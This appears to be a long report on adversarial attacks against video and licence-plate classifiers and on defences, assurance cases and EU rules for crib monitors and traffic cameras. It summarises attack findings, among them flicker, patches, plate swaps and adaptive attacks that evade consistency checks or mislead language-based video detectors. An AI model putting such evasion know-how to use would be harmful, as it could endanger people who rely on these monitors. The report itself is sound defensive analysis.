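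Bad data led to a police stop in Plymouth, Minnesota, in June 2026. Joel Feder, a motoring journalist, was test-driving a Range Rover with the plate "34 10 DTM", on which the "10" is smaller than the other characters. Somebody had reported a plate stolen in California, and the entry in the national crime database left out the "10". Flock's cameras flagged the Range Rover twice. According to CBS News' *Flock cameras wrongly flag plates as stolen* (2026), four police cars surrounded it, Feder got out with his hands up, and an officer patted him down.

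A full-sized "10" would not have prevented the alert. Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026) quotes Flock as explaining that police want an alert even when only part of a plate matches, because a partial plate is sometimes all they have at first. This is the same trade-off as in setting the threshold on a crib monitor. Police have chosen to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer wanted cars, which is reasonable only if an officer checks the whole plate before the stop. Flock says it tries to train officers to do this.

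Police don't always catch a misread plate in time. In February 2026, a Flock camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread an SUV's plate. Officers held a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat alone in the back, and took several minutes to realise the mistake. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) includes the case, but it is a list by a legal group that campaigns and litigates on the subject, so it can't show how common such stops are. Interia mentions others that ended in jail and one in which a police dog attacked the driver. Hughes (2026), in *Flock Cameras Are Going To Get Drivers Killed*, argues that police put far too much trust in these systems. Sherwood and Roseville support his argument, since both had misreadings but only Roseville's checks are known to have caught them all.

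An attacker could try to cause such a stop on purpose. The impersonation frame from the Texas study sometimes made a plate reader report a chosen number, which could be one on a hot list. But an officer who reads the plate before stopping the car would see that it doesn't match the reported number.

Thieves already use a simpler method to get past the officer's check. They put a plate from an inconspicuous car on a stolen one, so the camera reads the plate correctly and the officer confirms the reading. In two months, Los Angeles police recovered 24 stolen plates from cars that nobody had reported stolen. Reading plates more accurately wouldn't expose the swap, but checking the car against the vehicle register could.

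## Do the defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail against a new attack designed to get around it. Defensive distillation, an early defence for image classifiers, cut the attack success rate on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%, as Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues report in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025). It did so by making the gradients that attackers used about 10³⁰ times smaller. But smaller gradients only make a perturbation harder to compute. An attacker who knows about the defence can compute one on an undefended substitute model, and it may also fool the defended network.

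A convincing test of a defence includes an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence. It also includes other kinds of attack, because an attacker whose pixel changes fail can try a lamp or a printed pattern instead. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that no single defence works against every attack.

### Training on attacked video

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to classify them correctly. It solves two problems, one inside the other:

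min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is a training clip, y is its correct label, θ is the model's weights and δ is a perturbation within the budget. The inner search finds the perturbation that most increases the model's error, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that error.

In the linear model from the first section, a change of 2 brightness steps lowered the score for a fall by about 4.7. Training can shrink that drop only by making the weights smaller overall, so the model learns to rely on a few strong clues instead of many faint ones. The faint clues also help with ordinary video, which is one reason accuracy usually decreases.

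If the inner search takes ten steps, each weight update needs about eleven runs through the network instead of one, and with video each run covers a whole clip. The same perturbation budget also allows stronger attacks on video, because the small effects add up over more pixel values.

Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, tested how far the protection extends beyond the attack used in training. The table gives the share of UCF-101 clips that their network classified correctly.

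| Training | No attack | Faint perturbation | Patch | Patterned border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips | 89.0% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Faint perturbations | 78.6% | 49.0% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Patches | 82.6% | 12.5% | 69.0% | 54.0% |
| MultiBN | 74.2% | 44.6% | 58.6% | 44.3% |

Training on faint perturbations gave almost no protection against patches or borders. Lo and Patel's own method, MultiBN, trains one network on perturbations and patches together. It has separate normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, for each kind of input, and a smaller network selects which layers to use. Lo and Patel also tried an adaptive attack designed to mislead the smaller network as well, but it did less damage than the ordinary white-box attack. The attacks in the table took only five steps, and a longer search can do more harm.

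MultiBN lowers accuracy on unaltered clips by nearly 15 percentage points. That loss would not be justified for a home camera under Raff and colleagues' equation, even if a successful attack did 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error.

### FrameShield and the problem of whole-video labels

Anomaly detectors are harder to train this way. Marking the exact frames of every crash takes a lot of work, so developers often label each video only as "normal" or "containing something abnormal". The model scores each segment of a video, and training compares the highest score with the video's label.

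The highest score is a poor target for a training attack. Suppose that a crash fills two segments, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. The gradient passes only through the segment with 0.9, so the attack alters that one and the model learns nothing about defending the other. A real attacker can alter both. Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025), in *FrameShield*, trained a detector with this weak kind of attack. On traffic video, a stronger attack still lowered its AUC from 0.862 to 0.261. (An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing.)

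Their own method, FrameShield, cuts each video into segments of 16 frames and attacks every segment during training, which requires a label for every segment. To produce these labels, it first puts a model that links video to text through ordinary training, using labels for whole videos. The model compares each segment with the words "normal" and "abnormal". Once trained, it labels the segments of the abnormal training videos, counting any score above 0.5 as abnormal. All segments of normal videos are labelled normal.

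Some of the guessed labels are wrong, and adversarial training makes these errors more harmful. If a crash segment is labelled "normal", the training attack makes it look even more like a crash, and the training then penalises the model for recognising it. Nafez and colleagues therefore add artificial anomalies whose labels are certain. They take a stretch of normal video, find a prominent region, severely distort a rectangle around it and move the rectangle along a curved path through the following frames. In the second stage, the model trains on both real and artificial segments, and a ten-step attack on each video uses the labels of all its segments.

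The table shows the AUC before and after a 1,000-step white-box attack. The ordinary model is the same one without adversarial training.

| Test frames | Ordinary model, before → after | FrameShield, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic videos | 0.934 → 0.074 | 0.851 → 0.772 |
| All crime videos | 0.878 → 0.093 | 0.802 → 0.787 |
| Abnormal traffic videos only | – | 0.509 → 0.300 |
| Abnormal crime videos only | – | 0.601 → 0.534 |

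The first two rows show a large improvement, but the third matters more for a crash detector. Within a video that contains a crash or another abnormal event, FrameShield is barely better than guessing at which frames are abnormal, even without an attack. It seems much better at recognising which videos contain something abnormal than at recognising when it happens. A live camera system has to detect the moment a crash begins, so FrameShield's results there could be closer to the third row than to the first. Rival detectors did little better on those videos before the attack, scoring 0.52 to 0.66, so adversarial training is not the main cause of this weakness.

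The overall AUC can also be misleading. In one of the paper's side experiments, the researchers lowered the cut-off for labelling segments from 0.5 to 0.3, and the AUC under attack rose to 0.812 across all traffic videos but fell to 0.110 within the abnormal ones.

FrameShield has no separate safeguard for an attacker to get around, so a white-box attack on its segment scores is already adaptive. Nafez and colleagues also used two stronger attack programs, which lowered the AUC across all traffic videos to about 0.73. Black-box attacks hardly affected FrameShield. Nafez and colleagues did not test patches, flicker or replayed footage. Lo and Patel's results suggest the protection might not extend to patches.

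The budget is a more serious limitation. The main tests allowed pixel values to change by at most half a brightness step, but ordinary video stores whole steps, so the smallest change an intruder can make by editing the stream is twice that amount. Li and colleagues' care-home attack changed pixel values by up to 10 steps. Training for a larger budget did not work. On street video with correct labels for every frame, training with one step instead of half a step lowered the AUC on unaltered video from 0.954 to 0.681.

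Training takes about 30 hours on two gaming graphics cards, plus four hours for the first stage, which is modest for a manufacturer. But a manufacturer can't simply add adversarial training to an existing detector. When the researchers applied it to four other detectors, none scored above 0.20 on traffic video under attack. Two kept their pretrained feature extractor frozen, so the part most open to attack never changed. The same problem could arise with a monitor that keeps much of I3D frozen.

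### Describing the scene in words did not help

Nafez and colleagues also attacked Holmes-VAU and LAVAD, two detectors that use language models and turn video into written descriptions. The attack pushed their output towards "a car accident" for normal videos and "everything is normal" for abnormal ones. On crime video, the AUC fell from 0.889 to 0.142 for Holmes-VAU and from 0.803 to 0.187 for LAVAD.

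The studies of vision-language models in the earlier section did not include this comparison. With full access to both kinds of detector, attackers reduced the scores of older ones without adversarial training to between 0 and 0.12 on the same collection, so the language-based ones were slightly harder to mislead but still failed.

As with vision-language models, the most accurate video classifiers are not always the most robust. *VCR-Bench* (2026) compared several and found that UniFormerV2 was the most accurate without an attack but highly vulnerable to attacks. Some older, less accurate networks withstood the attacks better.

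### Detecting an attack instead of resisting it

A second approach leaves the classifier vulnerable and adds a check for signs of an attack. Mumcu and Yilmaz, in *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models*, compare an action classifier with CLIP, a public model that measures how well a picture matches a phrase. CLIP compares 32 frames of the clip with the name of every action, and the software averages the results and turns them into probabilities. If a is the classifier's probability for an action and c is CLIP's, the warning score is

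½ × Σ (a − c) × ln(a / c)

Suppose there are only two actions, falling and sitting, and CLIP gives a clip an 80% chance of showing a fall. If the classifier gives a fall a 90% chance, the score is about 0.04. If an attack has lowered the classifier's figure to 10%, the score is about 1.25, and the system warns that somebody may have altered the video.

In tests with four attacks on four classifiers, the better version had an average AUC of 0.911 and never fell below 0.837. It scored 0.87 to 0.91 against one of these attacks, Pony and colleagues' flicker. *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) had earlier proposed shuffling the frames, because many perturbations depend on their order. Mumcu and Yilmaz turned this into a detector too, but it averaged only 0.645. An attacker could also evade it by repeating a single-frame perturbation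 across frames, as Li and colleagues did.

CLIP receives the same altered image as the classifier, and its weights are public. An adaptive attacker can therefore search for a perturbation that changes the classifier's label while keeping the warning score low. Mumcu and Yilmaz did not test such an attack, but they concede that one that also fools the vision-language model could succeed. LAVAD's failure makes such success more plausible, because LAVAD also uses a CLIP image encoder.

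Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, did test an adaptive attack. The three Qualcomm researchers run two models on each picture: an object detector, which draws boxes, and a segmentation model, which traces outlines. An object counts as a match if both models give it the same label and a similar position. The consistency score works out as

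2 × matches / (objects from the detector + objects from the segmentation model)

If each model reports ten objects and nine match, the score is 0.9. If an attack makes one model report 20 objects, two of which match, the score falls to about 0.13. On driving images, the best pairs of models had an AUC of 0.999 when the attack targeted one of the two. In the adaptive attack, the researchers tried to mislead both models and make their mistakes agree. The AUC fell to 0.95, which they still consider very high, though they acknowledge that their attack could be improved.

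Neither study reports a false alarm rate that a camera owner could use. Mumcu and Yilmaz set the threshold from the scores of unaltered clips, so the owner can choose the rate, but they don't report how many attacks the system detects at that rate. The table shows estimates calculated from the AUCs. These estimates assume that the system checks the video every five seconds, or 17,280 times a day, and that the scores of altered and unaltered video follow bell curves of equal width.

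| False warnings a day | Share of unaltered clips flagged | Detected by the CLIP check (AUC 0.911) | Detected by the two-model check (0.999) | Same check, adaptive attack (0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 864 | 5% | 60% | 99.7% | 75% |
| 173 | 1% | 34% | 98% | 50% |
| 17 | 0.1% | 12% | 90% | 22% |
| 1 | 0.006% | 2.6% | 70% | 6% |

A family would probably tolerate at most one false warning a day. At that rate, the fall in AUC from 0.999 to 0.95 would cut the share of altered clips detected from 70% to 6%. These percentages depend on an assumed shape for the ROC curves, and the true curves may differ, so a buyer should ask for the measured detection rate at an acceptable number of false warnings.

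The system can detect a long attack more reliably by counting warnings. Even if the check flags only 2.6% of attacked clips, a universal perturbation that runs for an hour would set off about 18 warnings, while an ordinary hour would produce almost none. This doesn't work if the check fails on every clip from the same room, and it helps little against an attack that lasts only a few clips.

Both checks are also weak against edited footage. If an attacker erases a pedestrian from the stream or replays an old recording, CLIP will agree with the classifier, and the two driving models will agree with each other, because the altered picture is consistent. The two-model check may also suit a busy road better than a bedroom. If an attack makes both models miss the only person in the room, there is no detected person on which their outputs could differ.

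Chen and colleagues tried one physical attack, a printed stop sign that fooled the object detector from 20 and 25 metres away. The segmentation model still found the sign, and the system logged a warning. They had designed the sign to fool only the detector, so this was not an adaptive test.

### What a certificate against patches guarantees

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof instead of evidence that it has withstood attacks. When the proof succeeds for a test image, no patch of a stated size can change the output, whatever its pattern or position, even if the attacker knows the defence. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the software classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

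PatchCleanser, the best-known method of this kind, hides parts of the picture. In a version for traffic signs, it runs the classifier 36 times, each time with a blank square in a different place. The squares overlap enough for at least one to cover the patch completely, wherever it is. If all 36 runs give the same answer, PatchCleanser accepts it. If they disagree, it goes back to each picture that gave a minority answer and adds a second blank square, trying every position in turn. It accepts a minority answer only if that answer never changes, and otherwise keeps the majority answer.

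The proof requires the classifier to label the unaltered picture correctly under every pair of squares and under each square alone, which makes 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 combinations. If it does, the second round rejects any wrong minority answer, because one of the second squares covers the patch and restores the correct label. If most first-round answers are wrong, the square that covers the patch gives a correct minority answer, which the second round accepts.

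In *CertMask* (2025), Lyu, Lin and colleagues report that PatchCleanser correctly classified 83.9% of unaltered pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and certified 62.1% against one square patch covering 2% of the picture. The same classifier scored 84.8% without a defence, so PatchCleanser lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

PatchCleanser also makes the model much slower. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that defences of this kind often need 10 to 100 times as much computing as an undefended model. At 36 runs per frame, a crash detector that uses six frames a second would need 216 runs a second when the answers agree, and up to about 4,000 when they don't. The PatchCURE design can run about as fast as an undefended model, but its fastest versions certify fewer pictures than PatchCleanser does.

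Lyu and colleagues report a higher certified accuracy of 75.5% with CertMask, which needs only one round of masking. But by their formula, that round takes about 1,176 masked copies of each picture. The voting rule may also be flawed. Exactly six copies hide the patch completely, so the software looks for a label that appears exactly six times and otherwise takes the majority. If the patch fails to mislead the classifier in one other copy, the correct label appears seven times and a wrong majority could win. Their theorems prove that the masks cover the patch but don't rule out this failure, so the 75.5% needs more scrutiny than PatchCleanser's figure.

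Road images can be much harder to certify. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of German traffic signs with normally trained classifiers. One blank square could hide the digits that distinguish a 30 speed limit sign from an 80 sign. After the researchers trained the classifiers on masked signs, certified accuracy rose to between 53.5% and 60.0%. With the defence running, the better classifier labelled 93.7% of unaltered signs correctly, compared with 99.2% for a normally trained classifier without the defence.

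Saxena and colleagues also tested actual adversarial patches, but only digital ones designed against the undefended classifiers. The better classifier labelled 85.7% of the patched signs correctly with the defence and 80.7% without it. With normal training, the defence made the results slightly worse.

Number plates are even harder to protect by masking because their characters are largely independent. If a blank square hides one character, a model cannot be trained to recover it from the others. The Texas rim surrounds the plate, so a square large enough to cover the rim would hide the plate too. Masking suits simpler questions, such as whether a vehicle is present, but the patterned Toyota exceeds any 2% limit when it fills much of the picture. In a wide view of a bedroom, a blank square might hide a person who has fallen.

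An operator also can't use the guarantee to tell which live pictures are safe. The proof needs the correct label, which a working camera doesn't have, so developers use it only for evaluation, as *PatchDEMUX* (2025) explains. A certified accuracy of 60% applies to a set of test images and doesn't cover two patches, a flickering lamp or a perturbation of the whole frame.

Defences that need less computation come with no proof of robustness. *PatchBlock* (2026) describes one for small devices that kept accuracy at 68.65% under a patch attack, compared with about 60% for rival defences. That accuracy may drop against an attacker who designs a patch to get past the defence.

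### Adding a second sensor

All these defences use the same video stream, so altering it can affect every part of the system. A microphone, a radar unit or a wearable fall sensor takes its own measurement, so an attacker has to deal with each one separately.

How much a second sensor helps depends on how the system combines the two. Suppose a camera detects 90% of falls and a radar unit 80%, and their misses are independent. A system that alerts when either sensor detects a fall catches 98% of falls, while one that requires both catches 72%. If an attacker suppresses every camera detection, the first system still catches 80% and the second catches none. However, the first system also raises the false alarms of both sensors. A compromise is to alert at once when both sensors detect a fall and ask a carer to check when only one does.

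Each sensor requires something different from the attacker:

- **Radar** measures reflected radio waves, so lamps, printed patterns and edited video don't affect it. An attacker would have to block it, move it or interfere with its signal.
- **A microphone** may pick up a fall or a crash that the camera misses. A loud television can drown out the sound, and a recording could cause a false alarm.
- **A wearable** detects sudden movement and goes wherever the resident goes. An abusive relative can take it off her wrist, and she may forget to charge it.

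On the road, radar or a wire loop under the surface can count vehicles. If either detects a car that the camera's software misses, the system can save the picture for a person to check. That would make a patterned wrap less useful to an attacker, but it wouldn't identify a car whose plate the software had misread.

The extra sensor helps less if it shares a weak point with the camera. If both send their alerts over the same home Wi-Fi, the disruption that Mumcu, Doshi and Yilmaz demonstrated could block both, so a mobile connection for the second sensor may help more than a better classifier. An insider with the password to an app that controls both devices could also turn them off. Separate accounts, and an alert to another relative whenever either device goes offline, would make this tampering harder to hide.

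## What evidence should a deployer have before relying on the classifier?

A care home that adds radar to its cameras still has to decide whether staff can rely on the combined system at night. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power support such decisions with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They divide one broad claim into narrower ones until a test result or record supports each. A supplier of crib monitors or junction cameras could write an assurance case too, and a buyer could then check it for gaps.

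### A pattern for the argument

The University of York publishes a method for building such a case when part of the system learns from data. It is called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. **Scope:** describe the system and its surroundings, and decide which safety requirements fall on the model.
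2. **Requirements:** turn these into figures that a model can meet or miss.
3. **Data:** specify and collect the examples for training and testing.
4. **Learning:** train the model and record the reason for each choice.
5. **Verification:** test it on data that the developers have not used.
6. **Deployment:** test it inside the finished product and keep checking it in use.

A failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

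Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the second stage with a self-driving car that must obey stop signs. They ask how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, how many signs a car meets in that distance, and in how many frames each sign appears. They end up requiring the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres and to report a nonexistent one in fewer than 1% of frames. On a crib monitor, a 1% error rate would cause far too many false alerts, as calculated earlier, so a supplier can't borrow figures from another use.

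AMLAS covers only the model. It assumes somebody has already identified the hazards correctly, and it mainly suits models trained on labelled examples. Paterson and colleagues say generative models are not their main concern, so a camera that describes scenes with Gemini would need a different or extended method.

According to Paterson and colleagues, Hawkins and others have applied the method in full to a wildfire alert system. Its two hazards were a missed fire and a false report, which are similar to the hazards of a home monitor. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and notes that the process yields 34 pieces of evidence. These cases suggest the method is workable, but they don't compare accident rates with and without it.

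### The case for a crib monitor

The top claim might be that, even if a specified kind of attacker interferes, the monitor will either alert an adult in time when a baby starts to climb out or warn the adult that it can't. The table breaks this into narrower claims and gives the equivalents for a camera that detects crashes at a junction.

| Part of the case | Crib monitor | Junction camera |
|---|---|---|
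| Intended use | One baby in one crib, with an adult close enough to respond | Crashes at one junction, with operators on duty |
| Hazards | Missed climb, repeated false alarms, silent loss of video | Late ambulance, operators swamped by alerts, a crossing wrongly reported clear |
| Attacker | A household member with the app, or an outsider on the Wi-Fi | Somebody with a lamp or a printed pattern, or an intruder in the roadside cabinet |
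| Data | Nurseries that the developers never used, by day and in night mode | Junctions that they never used, in rain, glare and darkness |
| Robustness | Enough climbs caught under each attack within the attacker's reach | Enough crashes caught under the same condition |
| Fallback | The phone wakes an adult | Operators take over, and roadside signals report "unknown" |
| Monitoring in service | The maker collects missed climbs and false alarms | The authority compares alerts with police and ambulance records |
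| Updates | A new model passes the same tests before it replaces the old one | A few junctions try it first |

Hawkins and colleagues treat people as part of the system. If a parent is the fallback, the safety case has to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. A monitor may therefore need higher recall when the parent is two floors away than when the parent is in the next room.

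Suppose that a baby tries to climb out 24 times a year and that a parent notices half of the attempts without help. If the family would accept one unnoticed climb every two years, the monitor may miss at most this share:

0.5 / (24 × 0.5) ≈ 4.2%

The required recall is therefore about 96%. If the Cincinnati crib model's overall recall of 87% held for climbs, it would miss about three climbs every two years.

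The supplier also needs enough test events to support the figure. If it tests n separate climbs and misses none, it can claim with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below m when

(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For 4.2%, that takes 71 climbs, or 112 if the monitor misses one. The climbs should come from many babies, because seventy clips of the same child in the same crib would be much weaker evidence. To claim with the same confidence that false alarms come less than once a week, the supplier needs three weeks of normal video with no false alarms, ideally spread over many homes.

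In the attacker model, the supplier should state what access and knowledge it assumes the attacker has, and what it has left out. Hawkins and colleagues include a security requirement in the safety case only if it affects outputs that matter for safety. A perturbation that hides a climb therefore belongs in the safety case, while stolen footage, though a serious harm, belongs in a separate privacy case. A robust classifier is no defence against an attacker who can turn off notifications in the app, and the relevant evidence for that attack is a test in which a second adult gets a warning.

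### Data that match the nursery

Under AMLAS, data should be relevant to the place of use, complete across its conditions, accurately labelled, and balanced. For a crib monitor, relevant data match the height and angle of the camera, and complete data include night mode, blankets, siblings and pets. As an example of poor balance, Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting kidney failure that was trained on data from patients who were 93.6% male.

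Accurate labels can be hard to get. In a medical example from the same guidance, a model's errors fell by 30% after three eye specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of majority vote. People who label crib videos may also disagree about when standing at the rail becomes climbing, and an alert two seconds later could be too late.

*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons why test scores come out too high. One is the overlap between training and test data mentioned earlier, which can result from neighbouring frames or repeated visits to one place. The other is that developers tend to keep adjusting a model until it passes the test, which gradually fits the model to the test data. A supplier can reduce both problems by splitting the data by household and giving the final test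 set to a separate team.

The Bosch researchers also warn that the world changes after a classifier is trained. For a road camera, the change may be new car models. A baby changes much faster, and one who could barely sit when the parents bought the monitor may be standing a few months later, so the supplier should report results by age.

### What a sound robustness test reports

In their April 2026 survey, Dela Cruz and colleagues write that the most convincing studies of attacks on surveillance report whether the error lasts over time, whether it survives a change of camera or distance, whether it affects visible and infrared video together, and whether a person could realistically carry or wear the attack. They arrange the tests as a ladder with five rungs and find that most papers cover only the early rungs. Their survey covers cameras that detect and follow people, so the examples in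 the table adapt the ladder to cameras that watch cribs and road junctions.

| Rung | Crib monitor | Junction camera |
|---|---|---|
| Digital test | Altered clips go straight to the model | Altered traffic frames go straight to the model |
| Laboratory test | A flickering lamp in a mock nursery | A patterned car in a car park |
| Varied conditions | Several cameras, mounting heights and levels of daylight | Several cameras, distances and kinds of weather |
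| Persistence over time | The whole climb, up to the alert | The whole pass, including the vehicle's identity |
| Several sensors, attack switched on at will | Colour and night mode, with the lamp off at first | Visible and thermal video, with a pattern revealed late |

Some patterns and heated garments have an effect only when the wearer activates them, so a system can work perfectly through weeks of acceptance trials and then fail when someone activates one. A month without problems in a care home is useful evidence about false alarms, but almost no evidence about attacks.

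None of the home attacks described earlier has a measured success rate for whole events, such as a complete fall, in a real room. The care-home perturbation was tested only digitally. The flickering lamp was tested in a laboratory, but without a success rate. The Texas number-plate rim was tested more extensively, at several distances and in several kinds of light, but not on a car driving past.

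The main result should be harm at the system level. A report on a crib monitor might state it in terms a parent can understand: "In 60 staged climbs in 20 nurseries, the monitor sounded an alarm within ten seconds 57 times without interference and 41 times under a flicker designed against this version." The success rate under the flicker is 68%, but with only 60 climbs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 79%, so the report should give this range too.

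Tests should not let babies fall out of cribs, so the supplier could stage climbs with a moving doll, or with a child and an adult at arm's length, and should state which it used. Staged climbs may be easier to detect than real ones, so the supplier also needs recordings of real climbs from ordinary use. These recordings can show whether the staged climbs resemble real ones, but not how a lamp would have affected the scene.

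Averages can hide the errors that matter. Willers and colleagues describe a slow car whose detector misses a pedestrian 500 metres away. Common measures count this the same as missing a pedestrian directly in front of the car. Similarly, a crib monitor that labels a sitting baby as lying down makes a harmless error, but an average combines such errors with missed climbs. The test report should therefore give the recall for climbs separately.

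A curve showing how performance changes as conditions worsen is more informative than a single pass mark. Paterson and colleagues, for example, increase simulated fog until the detector no longer meets its requirement. A supplier could similarly plot the share of climbs caught against the strength of the flicker or the perturbation budget. A buyer could then see whether the monitor fails gradually or suddenly, and whether an attacker could manage an attack strong enough to make it fail. The attack used in the test should be adaptive, for the reasons in the previous section.

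The supplier should run these tests on the camera it sells. Engineers often store a model's weights less precisely to fit the model on a small processor, and this can change its outputs. Paterson and colleagues repeat the verification on the final hardware for this reason.

### Runtime checks and safe failure

Some errors will get through any test, so the product needs a way to detect them in use. Ferreira and colleagues describe a safety monitor as a component that checks whether a safety property still holds and starts a corrective action if it doesn't. The monitor should be simple so that it rarely fails. They also argue that it should be judged by how many wrong outputs it catches, because some unusual inputs cause no errors and some ordinary ones do. Adversarial inputs are likely to fool general-purpose monitors, which is a reason to check plain facts about the video as well as the model's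 confidence.

A deployer should have evidence that the system detects when new pictures stop arriving. In a baby monitor, for example, the camera can send a short signal every ten seconds, and the parent's phone can sound an alarm after three missing signals. The phone has to raise the alarm because a camera without power or Wi-Fi can't. The half-minute delay avoids an alarm for every brief dropout. A frozen picture needs a separate check, since the camera may keep sending signals. Comparing frames isn't always enough, because compression can make real pictures of a sleeping baby look identical.

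A code attached to each frame is more reliable:

tag = MAC(key, counter, frame)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that the camera calculates from a secret key, a counter and the frame. The receiver repeats the calculation, and the tags differ if somebody has edited the frame. The counter goes backwards if somebody replays old video. An ordinary encrypted connection already detects changes between its two ends, so these tags help most when the video passes through a recorder or a server on the way. They don't detect changes made to the picture before the camera calculates the tag, whether by a lamp, a printed pattern or malware.

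Knowledge of the scene provides another check. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a pedestrian still exists when a detector loses him for a few frames, so the software can keep assuming he is there. Similarly, a baby can't leave a crib unless she climbs out or somebody lifts her. If the software loses the baby without detecting an adult, it should alert the parent instead of recording an empty crib. This would catch some attacks that erase the baby from the video, though an attacker could still insert an old recording of her asleep.

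The right response depends on who can take over. In an example from AMLAS, a car hands control back to its driver when the light falls below a set level. This assumes that the driver is alert. A parent may be asleep and miss a small grey icon in the app, so the phone should ring and display a message that the monitor has stopped working. At a junction, equipment that signals to approaching cars whether a crossing is clear should report "unknown" when the video fails.

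A parent can test much of this in ten minutes by unplugging the camera, covering the lens and switching off the Wi-Fi in turn, and timing how long the phone takes to ring each time. A care home could repeat the test every month and keep the results.

### After installation

Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring after deployment. Online monitoring compares the model's behaviour with its requirements while it runs, and offline monitoring checks whether those requirements are still right. In one application of AMLAS, to software that helps diagnose prostate cancer, use in clinics revealed that the software could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The designers had not foreseen this hazard, so the team had to revisit its hazard analysis.

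A crib monitor's maker will hear about false alarms, because they annoy people, but it won't hear about a missed climb unless the parents report it. A button in the app for reporting misses and an occasional test with a doll would help. A road authority is better placed, since it can compare the camera's alerts with emergency calls and calculate how many crashes the camera missed.

A deployer needs new evidence each time the classifier is updated. Hawkins and colleagues apply the deployment stage to every version, not only the first, and suggest running a new system in the background while a stable one remains in control. The maker of a crib monitor could compare the old and new models' alerts for a few weeks before switching. It should also repeat the attack tests, with attacks designed against the new model, because a change that improves accuracy on ordinary inputs may make the model more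 vulnerable to attack.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Most binding rules for home cameras concern device security. The table lists the main rules and guides. NIST is the US standards institute, and ETSI is a European standards body.

| Rule or guide | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU security rules for radio equipment | Binding since August 2025 | Network security and privacy of connected products, including childcare devices |
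| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties from September 2026, most others from December 2027 | Secure settings, updates, protection against tampering |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies to high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Accuracy, robustness and attacks on the model |
| US medical-device law | Binding | Authorisation before sale for monitors that measure vital signs |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Voluntary | Terms for attacks on AI and ways to reduce them |
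| ETSI EN 303 645 | Voluntary standard | Basic security of consumer devices |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | Voluntary specification | Basic security of AI systems |

The Cyber Resilience Act lists baby monitoring systems and security cameras as "important" products. Their makers may assess the products themselves only if they follow recognised standards; otherwise, an outside body must do it. The act should make it harder for attackers to get into the video stream, but it doesn't require a test of whether they can mislead the classifier with a lamp. In the United States, a connected medical device needs a cybersecurity plan before it can go on sale, but a crib camera that only labels actions seems to fall outside that requirement.

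The closest legal requirement is Article 15 of the AI Act, which calls for measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. It does not specify how large a perturbation a system must withstand or what test score counts as a pass. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems without changing this article. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July.

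The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two routes to high-risk status, one of which is a list of uses in Annex III of the EU's AI Act. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the list includes AI intended as a safety component in managing road traffic. The amended law defines a safety component partly by whether it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A camera that detects crashes so that help can come would probably qualify, but a traffic counter or toll camera probably wouldn't unless its failure would endanger people.

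These rules apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A road authority that buys a crash detector today may therefore need the evidence while the camera is still in use.

The other route, through product law, applies if the AI is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body. The date for this route is 2 August 2028. A Wi-Fi crib camera is a regulated radio product, but the amendment excludes products that need an outside assessment only for reasons such as radio interference. An ordinary crib camera would therefore probably not be high-risk, but one that counts as a medical device and needs an outside assessment could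 be.

The European Commission's reading may still change. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The law firm William Fry concludes that the Commission has resisted pressure to interpret the high-risk category broadly.

### Should adversarial testing be compulsory?

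The first argument against requiring attack tests is their cost. Suppose a full set costs €60,000. A company that sells 200,000 cameras would pay 30 cents per camera, while one that sells 1,000 would pay €60, and both might have to pay again after an update. EU lawmakers gave a related reason for postponing the high-risk rules, saying that delays in technical standards and national assessment arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than they had expected.

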